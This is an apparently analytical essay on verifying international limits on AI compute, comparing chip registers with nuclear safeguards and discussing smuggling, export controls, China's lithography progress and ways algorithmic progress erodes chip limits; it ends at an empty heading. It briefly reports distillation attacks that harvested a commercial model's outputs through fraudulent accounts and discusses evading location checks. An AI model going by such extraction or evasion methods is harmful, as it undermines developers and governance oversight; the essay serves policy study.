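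The greatest difficulty is that a count of chips that began now would have no figure for the opening stock to compare with. Uranium, by contrast, enters the IAEA's full accounts as soon as it is pure enough to enrich.

Estimates of smuggling have the same problem. Epoch AI's figure of 290,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China is a minimum, equal to about 1.4% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips in its worldwide count. That count includes 4.5 million chips without known owners, but these include chips sold legally to China and chips held by many ordinary small buyers, so 4.5 million is far too high an estimate of smuggling.

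The two figures differ by a factor of about 15. Even the million chips that *How to Catch a GPU* expects to remain unaccounted for after further research would be 5% of the total, or 25 times the percentage error that the IAEA expects at an enrichment plant. The comparison is rough, because a chip whose owner is unknown does not necessarily belong to someone forbidden to have it. Most of the million are probably used legally by companies that never announced their purchases.

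### The Megaspeed inquiry

An investigation in Singapore shows that it can be hard to trace chips even when the seller and buyer are both known. Megaspeed, a cloud company that rents out computing power for training AI, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. Faisal (2026), in *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*, reports that American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it helped Chinese customers obtain export-controlled Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

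The US Commerce Department opened the inquiry after noticing suspicious activity while watching for diverted chips, according to AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026). In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. American and Singaporean officials inspected a site the next month.

On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. American suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything covered by the export rules, and officials will normally refuse it. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not claim that any had occurred. Singapore is still investigating, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist*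 (2026), and the US Justice Department is leading a criminal inquiry.

The case does not yet prove smuggling, but it is good evidence of how slowly officials can act on a suspicion. At least 22 months passed between the first suspicion and the listing, enough time for seven consecutive 90-day training runs. Some of the delay may have been political. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis of American technology controls, mentions reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted officials, and that the listing then stalled for months. If those reports are right, better records alone would not have sped up the decision.

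Whether counting chips would help also depends on the kind of diversion officials suspect. A company can send chips to China, or it can keep them in Malaysia and let a Chinese customer use them over the internet. An inspector could discover that chips were missing in the first case, but in the second every chip would be where the register lists it.

### Checking where a chip is

The location checks that Scher and Thiergart described rely on how quickly a chip answers a server in a known place. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server.

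A server in Singapore could use a chip's response time to show that the chip had not gone to mainland China, whose nearest point, on the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometres away. A chip can seem farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but it cannot reply early to seem closer. Signals in real networks travel more slowly than light in a vacuum and take indirect routes, so a chip in a permitted location may fail the test if the server is too far away. The checks would therefore need servers in many places.

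Anyone who extracted a chip's cryptographic key could fake its location, so location checks are more reliable against a trading company than against a government whose own chip laboratories might be able to extract the key.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that it would be enough for inspectors to see afterwards that someone had tampered with such equipment, even if they could not prevent it. Seals on uranium cylinders work the same way. But a seal is useful only if inspectors can check it, so a broken seal on a chip would go unnoticed in a country that refuses inspections. Inspectors have had this problem with uranium in Iran.

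The paper also notes that export controls alone give a government no way to verify what happens after a sale. Officials can refuse a licence, but after granting one they depend on visits, the seller's records and what the buyer tells them. Location checks would improve on this, but only for chips whose owners keep them connected. Disconnecting a chip would raise suspicion without revealing where it had gone.

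### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese developers could legally use advanced American chips by renting them in other countries. According to Rhodium Group, an interim US rule closes this route, requires more licences for five countries where the risk of diversion is high, and restricts Chinese chip designers' access to foreign factories. The law firm Morrison Foerster dates the rule to 19 November and says it requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

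Remote access, smuggling and licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips would probably supply a large share of Chinese firms' computing power. Rhodium Group estimates that the United States would have 6 times as much computing power in 2027 as Chinese firms could use, or 12 times as much if rules against remote access and smuggling were strictly enforced and the H200 licences ended. If the American total stayed about the same, the three channels would account for roughly half of the computing power that Chinese firms could otherwise use. These estimates come from a scenario, not a count, and do not separate smuggled chips from those that Chinese firms rent or buy legally.

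To enforce the new rule, officials have to know who is using a chip as well as where it is. The owner of the data centre has much of this information already. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the bills and usage records of cloud companies as evidence governments could use now. These records show how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected. According to the paper, customer identity checks like those at banks could follow soon.

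A developer might avoid such checks by renting through a front company or dividing the work among several suppliers. Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their activity. At a data centre with millions of separate jobs, even a small error rate would produce many false alarms.

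A meter on the chip would be harder to avoid. Nvidia's H100 already counts the operations it performs, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and an owner could interfere with them. According to the paper, the leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure meters, and it would take another 4 years for enough chips to have them. Chips sold before then would remain in use without meters.

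Using chips remotely has no close equivalent in the nuclear case. A state that rented centrifuges abroad could not make a bomb unless the owner handed over the enriched uranium, which would have to cross a border, where inspectors might find it. A model trained on rented chips can leave the data centre as a file, with no physical shipment to inspect.

### How much could go missing, and for how long

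The two systems differ in how much they can afford to lose, how accurate they are and how quickly they have to react.

| | Highly enriched uranium | Low-enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss that matters | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 32,000 chips for a run of 10²⁶ operations, 320 for 10²⁴ |
| Time needed to misuse it | 1 to 3 weeks from a pure compound | 3 to 12 months | 90 days |
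| Accuracy now | In Iran, 98% of the 60% stock verified before June 2025, no figure since | Expected error of 0.2% at an enrichment plant | Owners of about 5% still unknown after further research |
| When someone would notice | Within a month, if inspectors have access | Roughly within the conversion time | No fixed time; the Megaspeed inquiry took about two years to produce a listing |

A large training run needs a bigger share of the world's chips than a bomb does of the world's enrichment capacity. The 5,400 SWU for one bomb are about one part in 11,600 of a year's world capacity, while the 32,000 chips for a training run are about one part in 630 of those Epoch AI counted. An agreement that limited training to 10²⁶ operations could therefore work with less accurate accounts than the nuclear system can. Current chip accounts are still not accurate enough, because the million chips that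 might be unaccounted for would be enough for about 30 such runs at once.

With a complete register, inspectors could detect a loss of this size with relatively few random checks. If 32,000 of 20.2 million chips were missing, about 1,450 checks would give inspectors a 90% chance of detecting that at least one was missing, by Baker's formula. Repeating these checks monthly would probably reveal the loss before a 90-day run had finished. That would take about 17,000 checks a year, compared with the roughly 140,000 items that Baker thinks the IAEA examines.

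If the limit were lowered to 10²⁴ operations, a secret run of that size would need only 320 missing chips, and finding one of them would take about 145,000 checks each month, or 1.7 million a year. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues sets its limit there, so its supporters would need chips that report automatically or would have to accept that small thefts could go unnoticed.

Missing chips can also do more damage over time than a comparable loss of uranium, because chips can be reused. Once a state has used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in a bomb, it needs another 25 for the next one. The same 32,000 chips could complete four training runs of 10²⁶ operations every year until they wore out. Inspectors who found the chips late could still prevent later runs, but they could not recover models that the owner had already copied.

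Enriched uranium stays dangerous for much longer than chips do. It hardly decays, so the 440.9 kilograms that inspectors lost track of in 2025 will be just as useful for a bomb in 2050. Chips break down and fall behind newer models, so an inspection system that started late could miss some old chips and still become more reliable each year, provided it recorded every new chip as it left the factory.

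## Whether the chip supply chain will stay concentrated

Inspectors could record every new AI chip at the factory because so few factories make them. The United States uses the same concentration to keep the best chips and chipmaking machines out of China, which gives China a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two ways a state can use a central position in an economic network. The state can gather information from the network (the "panopticon effect") or cut an opponent off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). One of the paper's cases is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. Both effects depend on the opponent using the network, so a state that cuts its opponent off may also stop learning what the opponent is doing.

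### How denial encourages substitutes

Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, argues that governments now see the world economy as a contest to control as many chokepoints as possible and leave rivals with none. He finds this view in the Biden and Trump administrations and in Xi Jinping's government. He argues that it overlooks what scholars of war call a security dilemma, a concept he applies to trade. When every country acts on this view at once, each one's attempt to protect itself looks threatening to the others, which respond in kind, and all of them end up less secure.

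ASML is Farrell's main example. American pressure already keeps its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines out of China. In October 2026 Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would also stop ASML and the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron from selling China less advanced deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. China might respond by withholding rare-earth metals, where it has its own chokepoint. American allies are nervous too. Farrell quotes a *New Yorker* article about European researchers who imagined that the Pentagon might decide that losing control of this equipment would be as dangerous as the spread of nuclear weapons, and demand a share in running ASML.

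The security dilemma explains why governments keep tightening controls, but it does not prove the controls fail. A government might accept a less secure world later if it expected a lead of a few years to be decisive.

Denial also helps Chinese toolmakers get their machines used in production. A new machine becomes reliable only after a chipmaker has spent years running it in production and working with the manufacturer to fix problems. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, consider this cooperation much harder to achieve than a working prototype. A chipmaker has little reason to give up production time to an inferior Chinese machine while it can buy from ASML, but it may have no choice once it can't.

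China wanted its own chip industry well before the controls of 2022. In the early 2000s the US Commerce Department talked of keeping China "two generations behind" in computer chips. According to *The End of Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, this led China to try harder to build its own. The recent controls have therefore probably strengthened an existing policy, and lifting them would not necessarily end it.

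### What happened under CoCom

From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted sales of military and dual-use technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) draws on CoCom's history to give three reasons to expect controls on China to weaken.

Lists of forbidden goods tend to grow, because civilian industry supports the armed forces and officials find it hard to say where to stop. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that were on sale almost everywhere. The controls on China also expanded, to more types of chip and 43 more countries in 2023, and to high-bandwidth memory and 24 more types of chipmaking equipment in December 2024. A longer list costs allied companies more sales and gives them more reason to look for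 exceptions.

The Soviet Union also obtained much of what CoCom denied it. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents were working to steal foreign technology. The US Defense Department calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Some Western companies knowingly helped, including Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, which sold milling equipment that the Soviets used to make quieter submarine propellers.

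Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union nevertheless stayed behind mainly because its planned economy could not make good use of the technology it had stolen. Managers had quotas to meet, and new methods got in the way of meeting them. China's companies are much better at absorbing foreign technology and improving on it, as they have shown with solar panels and batteries.

Their last reason is that allies disagree. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10% of CoCom countries' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. When allies hesitate, the United States can claim authority over foreign products that contain American parts, but foreign companies may then stop using those parts. After the United States imposed such rules on satellites, American companies' share of the world market fell from 63% in 1998 to 41% in 2005. *Challenges to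 Chokepoints*, Dylan's essay based on interviews with American and Dutch negotiators, reports that former officials gave the same worry as one reason for not using this power against ASML sooner.

This history is a good guide to how allies and smugglers behave, but a weaker guide to whether China can replace ASML. No single company had a monopoly on a machine needed to make solar panels or batteries. Some of the Chinese successes that Lind and Mastanduno cite also depended on foreign equipment. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, used imported DUV machines to produce advanced chips for Huawei, so those chips are better evidence of a gap in the controls than of a Chinese substitute. Lind and Mastanduno also accept that CoCom probably delayed the Soviet Union, and conclude that controls on a chokepoint work best in the short term, before the target adapts.

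### China's lithography machines

China's chipmakers depend on immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which can produce chips of the 7-nanometre generation by printing each layer in several passes. China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to figures used by Low and colleagues. Many arrived in a rush before new restrictions took effect. China's share of ASML's immersion DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024, according to Dylan.

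In July 2026 a state-backed company in Shanghai was reported to have started producing immersion DUV machines. The first machines were due to reach SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT that year, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com article relaying a report by The Information. ASML's shares fell more than 7% in a day. *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift* (Killian, 2026) suggests that this could be the start of a second semiconductor supply chain.

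The ChinaTechNews article contrasts the news with a forecast that Low and colleagues made only a month earlier. They expected China to reach large-scale commercial use in the mid-2030s, and the Chinese company is still far from that. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts its output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. At that rate, the company would need 36 years to match the number China imported in four years. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, describes the next step as "limited commercial deployment". The forecast could still be right, although that looks less likely than it did in June.

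EUV is much further away. A team that included former ASML employees completed a prototype machine in Shenzhen in early 2025, according to Envisioning's *Domestic Chip Lithography Prototype*, which cites Reuters. James reports that the machine had not produced any chips by August 2026. In October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented an EUV light source that it said contained 90% Chinese parts, and promised a commercial version in three to five years. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that the light source performs far below what chipmakers need and that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the United States that its controls are pointless.

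Low and colleagues expect China to use EUV machines commercially in the late 2030s. They base this estimate on ASML's experience. ASML shipped early EUV tools in 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV tools for commercial production until 2019. One case is weak evidence for a forecast, and China could move faster because it can learn from ASML's choices and has plenty of state money. In March 2026 Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted "pre-commercial" Chinese EUV tools by 2030. That is compatible with commercial use in the late 2030s, since ASML's tools were arguably pre-commercial for 13 years.

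### Chips and memory

SMIC's most advanced dependable process is N+2. TrendForce, a market research firm, lists seven Chinese designers, including Huawei, Cambricon and units of Alibaba and Baidu, that rely on it for their best AI chips. SMIC has newer processes, but TrendForce estimates that only about 20% of the chips made with them are usable.

Low yields are a problem for Cambricon too. Tom's Hardware reported that the company aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, up from an expected 142,000 in 2025, but that four out of five of its chips failed to meet their specifications. By comparison, it reported yields above 60% in test runs of TSMC's much more advanced 2-nanometre process. It also cited a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei processor.

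Poor yields make chips expensive but don't necessarily stop China from making many of them. To get 500,000 good chips at a yield of 20%, Cambricon would have to make 2.5 million. If about 60 fit on a wafer, that would take around 3,500 wafers a month for a year. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Cambricon would need about 6% of SMIC's 2026 capacity, though it has to compete for wafers with Huawei and with makers of phone chips.

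High-bandwidth memory is a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even if it supplements Chinese memory with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and slower substitutes. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease by 2030 as Chinese production grows. Chinese companies could buy this memory in large quantities until the United States restricted it in December 2024. The restriction came late but seems to be among the most effective controls.

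### Whether the controls are working

Supporters of the controls usually claim only that the controls delay China. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, argues that restricting the right chokepoints raises China's costs and lengthens its timelines (FDD 2025). Huawei's small share of production is good evidence for this. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) agrees that controls can delay China but doubts that they can secure lasting American leadership. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* describes one drawback, which is that American companies lose market share in China and, with it, some of the money they need to develop the next generation of technology.

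Lind and Mastanduno suggest that controls may speed up Chinese innovation. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance, while selling it chips would keep it dependent. Anthropic and many other supporters of strict controls reply that the United States has only a short time to use its lead, because AI may soon be able to build its own successors.

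Rhodium Group estimated in December 2026 how American and Chinese computing power would compare in 2030 under two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese firms could rent American computing power through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, the United States would end remote access, smuggling and the sale of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The table shows how many times as much computing power the United States would have as Chinese firms could use.

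| American policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 17 times | 5 times |

Stricter controls give the United States a bigger lead in both columns. But if Huang is right that strict controls make China's chip industry grow faster, the choice is between a looser policy with slow growth and a stricter one with fast growth. The lead is 5 times in either case, so the stricter policy would have gained the United States nothing by 2030 and would leave it facing a large Chinese supply chain that outsiders know little about.

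Rhodium Group varies American policy and Chinese growth separately, so its figures cannot show whether one causes the other. China's behaviour is some evidence against Huang's view. According to Rhodium Group, Beijing is trying to do without American chips to become self-reliant, which suggests that it would keep building its industry whatever the United States allowed. The controls may well have sped this up at first, but loosening them now would probably not make China dependent again. Rhodium Group thinks the United States will most likely end up between the two policies.

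### Why chips are harder to copy than centrifuges

The technology needed to make leading AI chips keeps advancing, unlike the centrifuge technology needed to make a bomb. TSMC began producing 7-nanometre chips in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre ones, while SMIC's most dependable process is still from the 7-nanometre generation. Soviet chipmakers had the same problem, because by the time they had copied a Western factory, Western companies were using newer technology.

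The equipment is also far more complicated. Low and colleagues report that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. The machine produces light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Only the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors that direct the light. Some maintenance requires skills that engineers can learn only from experience. Even ASML makes only about 70 EUV machines a year, according to Dylan. It is "highly unlikely" that anyone could completely bypass such a complex production network, according to War on the Rocks, an American website about security.

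A cheaper method could make much of this equipment unnecessary, just as the centrifuge replaced gaseous diffusion. Analysts most often mention nanoimprint, which stamps patterns onto the wafer instead of printing them with light. Canon has invested in it for years but has not found a way to keep the stamps from wearing out.

China could become a concern for inspectors without overcoming all these difficulties. If a Chinese chip did a third of the work of an Nvidia H100, a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 96,000 Chinese chips instead of 32,000 H100s. Those 96,000 chips are less than a fifth of what Cambricon alone hoped to make in 2026. A run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 1,000. Training on the Chinese chips would use more electricity and cost more, and the developer might have trouble making so many work together, but a government could accept all that. Lind and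 Mastanduno point out that the Soviet Union was behind in most technologies for decades and was still a dangerous opponent.

### Inspecting a second supply chain

The size of a Chinese supply chain would not make it hard to inspect. At least seven designers use the same SMIC process, and Huawei is adding two factories. Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 factories worldwide that make leading AI chips, and the total would still be manageable with a handful of Chinese ones added.

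Inspectors would need China's permission to enter those fabs, but they already need it to enter Chinese data centres. A second supply chain matters most if China refuses. Foreign governments can now learn a lot about China's chips without its help, because the sellers are outside China and have records. ASML knows where it delivered its machines and sends engineers to work on site. If Chinese companies made the machines, memory and chips, the sales records would all be in China. The IAEA had this difficulty with Iran's domestically made centrifuges once it lost access to the workshops that produced them.

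Estimates of Chinese output are already uncertain. The Tom's Hardware article on Huawei describes a plan to increase production of 7- and 5-nanometre chips fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach 500,000 by 2030. This implies a starting point of about 20,000, whereas SemiAnalysis estimated 45,000 for the end of 2025. The two figures may cover somewhat different things, but an inspector would want to resolve the difference.

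Denial adds to the uncertainty by giving companies a reason to hide. Lind and Mastanduno cite reports that Huawei was building factories under the names of dummy companies so it could keep buying American equipment. The aim is probably to deceive American suppliers and customs officials, but the same false names would mislead anyone trying to compile a list of fabs. The United States has also asked the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing machines in China, which would make the machines less reliable and remove foreign engineers from the factories.

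Outsiders could still monitor a second supply chain in part, through satellite photographs of new fabs and sales of foreign spare parts. The imported DUV machines will need those parts for years unless Chinese firms learn to make them. Outsiders could tell from this evidence that a new fab had opened and roughly how large it was, but not how many of its wafers became AI chips or where those chips went. Verifying a limit on chips would therefore depend almost entirely on what China agreed to show.

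### Trading chip access for limits on AI

If the chokepoint is likely to weaken, the United States could try to trade it for something more durable. Goldstein and Salib propose such a trade in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), written after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development of the most advanced AI. They think China will not agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to throttle China's progress, and to use that threat to win a deal that slows both countries.

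According to Rhodium Group, supporters of strict controls hold a different view. They think the United States can safely slow down only if controls hold China back at the same time. Under this approach, the controls replace an agreement, so China gets nothing for cooperating. A threat can produce an agreement only if China believes the United States will relax the controls in return.

China has some reason to believe that the United States would relax its chip controls as part of a deal. By August 2025 the Trump administration had again allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and of chip-design software, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. Lind and Mastanduno count this against the controls, because a restriction that officials trade away no longer weakens China's armed forces. The exchange is a useful precedent for Goldstein and Salib's purposes, although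 easing a trade restriction is a much smaller concession than China limiting its AI.

Rhodium Group's figures give a rough idea of what the offer would be worth in 2030. Assuming American computing power stayed the same, a change from the stricter policy to the looser one would give Chinese firms 3.4 times as much computing power if their own chip industry had grown slowly, but only about two thirds more if it had grown quickly. The threat also encourages China to build up that industry, which would make the threat less effective, so the United States would do better to make an offer early.

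An early agreement would also be easier to verify. Huawei still makes only a few percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, so even a poor estimate of past Chinese production would leave fairly few chips in doubt. That number will rise each year that Chinese fabs operate without inspection. An agreement that covered only imported chips would avoid the difficult question of access to those fabs, but it would miss a growing share of China's computing power.

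## Whether counting chips measures what AI can do

A complete register of chips would show how much computing a country can do, but it would show how dangerous the country's AI could become only if the amount of computing required for dangerous models stayed roughly the same.

As Panda argued, physics keeps this link tight for uranium. Even an efficient bomb needs about half as much uranium as a simple one, and better centrifuges don't change how much separative work it takes to enrich that uranium. Inspectors can therefore keep using much the same significant quantity for decades.

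AI has no such constant. In the earlier example, a secret 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations took 32,000 chips. Even if training a model with some dangerous ability takes a run of this size today, a developer might later get the same ability with fewer chips by using better algorithms, training on another model's answers, or doing more computing when the model is in use. A developer could also spread the chips over distant sites so that no one site stands out.

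### Better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing it takes, year by year, to train a model to a given level of ability. Their estimates differ enormously. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the improvement at about 1.6 times a year if the data and the size of the model stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* settles on about 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 times for models released between 2023 and 2025, and expects about 20 times for the following year. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the draft treaty.)

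The estimates are uncertain because companies seldom publish how much computing they used. A common method is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less computing, and draw a line through them, but the line may have only a handful of points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took roughly a fifth of the computing to train. If that rate continued for a year, the computing needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this figure to warn about the method.

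The studies also measure different things. Gundlach holds the data fixed, whereas Epoch AI thinks better data accounts for much of the progress. MIRI looks at how quickly developers match an ability that someone else has already reached. That rate is the most relevant to a limit on chips, because a government that wants to break the limit can copy proven methods.

Much of the measured progress in algorithms may be available only to developers with a lot of chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run of 3 × 10¹⁶. If that trend continued to 10²³ operations, the transformer would be more than 20,000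 times as efficient, but the largest experiments used only 10¹⁸ operations, so this figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. A developer limited to small runs would have gained far less from the transformer than one able to do large runs.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of computing to develop and test. If so, a limit on training would also slow the research that makes the limit less effective. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise suggests that progress could stall if the amount of computing stopped growing. It adds that researchers might then find methods better suited to small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

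### How fast 32,000 chips could shrink

If algorithms improve by a factor of r each year, the number of chips needed after t years is

32,000 / rᵗ.

If the number of chips needed falls threefold a year, the dangerous model needs about 3,600 chips in two years and 400 in four. Epoch AI's rate of tenfold a year is probably the best single estimate to use instead, because it covers all of training, including the later stages in which models learn to reason, and lies between the extremes. Epoch AI presents it as a guess, so the table also shows the ends of its range and Gundlach's lower figure.

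| Yearly improvement | Chips after one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 20,000 | 12,500 | 4,900 |
| 2 times | 16,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 times | 10,700 | 3,600 | 400 |
| 10 times | 3,200 | 320 | 3 |
| 50 times | 640 | 13 | Less than 1 |

At the slowest rate, inspectors would still be looking for thousands of chips after four years. At ten times a year, they would be looking for a few hundred after two years, and the draft treaty's limit of 16 chips for an unregistered group would become too high within four years.

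The smallest numbers in the table are not realistic. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte. Three H100s have a total of 240 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to hold a model of that size, let alone train it. Developers would first have to put the same ability into a much smaller model, and nobody knows how small that model could be.

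The two-year figures are easier to believe, and better hardware makes them more worrying. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work chips do per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If a government used new chips for the run that needs 320 H100s, the run would draw about 0.18 megawatts, slightly less than the small centrifuge plant described earlier.

Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improved, and would have to if the goal were to prevent a particular ability. But existing limits are under pressure to rise. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise this to 10²⁶ as the largest runs grow. A limit meant to cover only the biggest developers has to rise with their spending.

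Barnett, who works at MIRI, would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, and thinks any pause longer than a few months would probably require this. Inspectors could interview leading researchers regularly, since few people can advance the field and a secret programme that recruited them might attract notice. The interviews would be much less useful once AI systems could do the research themselves.

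Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research with no additional chips or human researchers. They could in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. The model also leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments, which may be one of the main obstacles. If such an acceleration did happen, even an accurate chip count might not reveal it.

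### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can do it too, by sending the stronger model many questions and collecting the replies. The weaker model then benefits from computing that another company paid for and that appears in that company's records. Uranium enrichment has no equivalent, because studying another country's bomb doesn't make enrichment cheaper.

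Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI named these companies and three others in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and say it makes development much faster and cheaper. But these disclosures do not measure how much of China's progress comes from distillation, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out.

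Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that distillation can cut the computing needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The reduction depends on how much of the stronger model's ability the developer wants to keep. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) scored 94.3% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% in science.

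Distillation therefore weakens a limit on chips most when the dangerous ability is narrow. A government that wanted the best general model would save less computing power by distilling, and it would still be behind whoever trained the original. Companies could also keep their strongest models private so that competitors could not copy them.

In the chip example, a threefold saving from distillation would immediately cut the number of chips from 32,000 to about 10,700, as much as a year of progress at the threefold rate. Applying the full saving on top of the faster rates in the table would count some of it twice, because some of the studies behind those rates include distilled models.

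### Computing when a model is used

A developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer, either to work through a problem in many steps or to produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it computes for longer during use. The training run would then need 320 chips instead of 32,000, but the model would need more computation each time it worked on a hard problem.

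According to Ansari, the main training thresholds, including the European one and the revoked American one, do not count this computing. A count of chips does include it, since the chips have to be somewhere. Barnett therefore thinks that if a model is dangerous only with a great deal of computing, its owner may need a large data centre that inspectors already monitor.

Slow cables between groups of chips are meant to prevent the training of AI models but not their ordinary use, so they would not help if ordinary use were the dangerous activity. Ansari reviewed 20 methods of monitoring, verifying or restricting how people use models. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a capable government that runs the model itself.

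Using a model also gets cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It attributes about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper chips and competition between companies. A dangerous use that needs a large data centre this year may therefore need only a small one a few years later.

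### Training at distant sites

Developers already train some models in more than one data centre, as Google did with its early Gemini models, and companies continue to publish research on making this more efficient. Scher and Thiergart expect this to cost somewhat more than training in one place, but not enough to discourage a government that wants to break an agreement.

Spreading a training run across many sites makes each site harder to find but does not reduce the total number of chips. It therefore hinders inspectors who search for buildings much more than those who track chips from the factory. Inspectors with a complete register would still notice that thousands of chips were missing, even if they couldn't find any of the sites.

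An incomplete register would weaken monitoring, because groups of chips too small to report could be combined for a forbidden training run. Barnett suggests responses such as lowering the size at which owners must register, limiting the memory of unmonitored groups, and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. But a lower registration threshold would bring many more owners under inspection, and a skilled government might disguise the traffic.

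### Bomb designs and model weights

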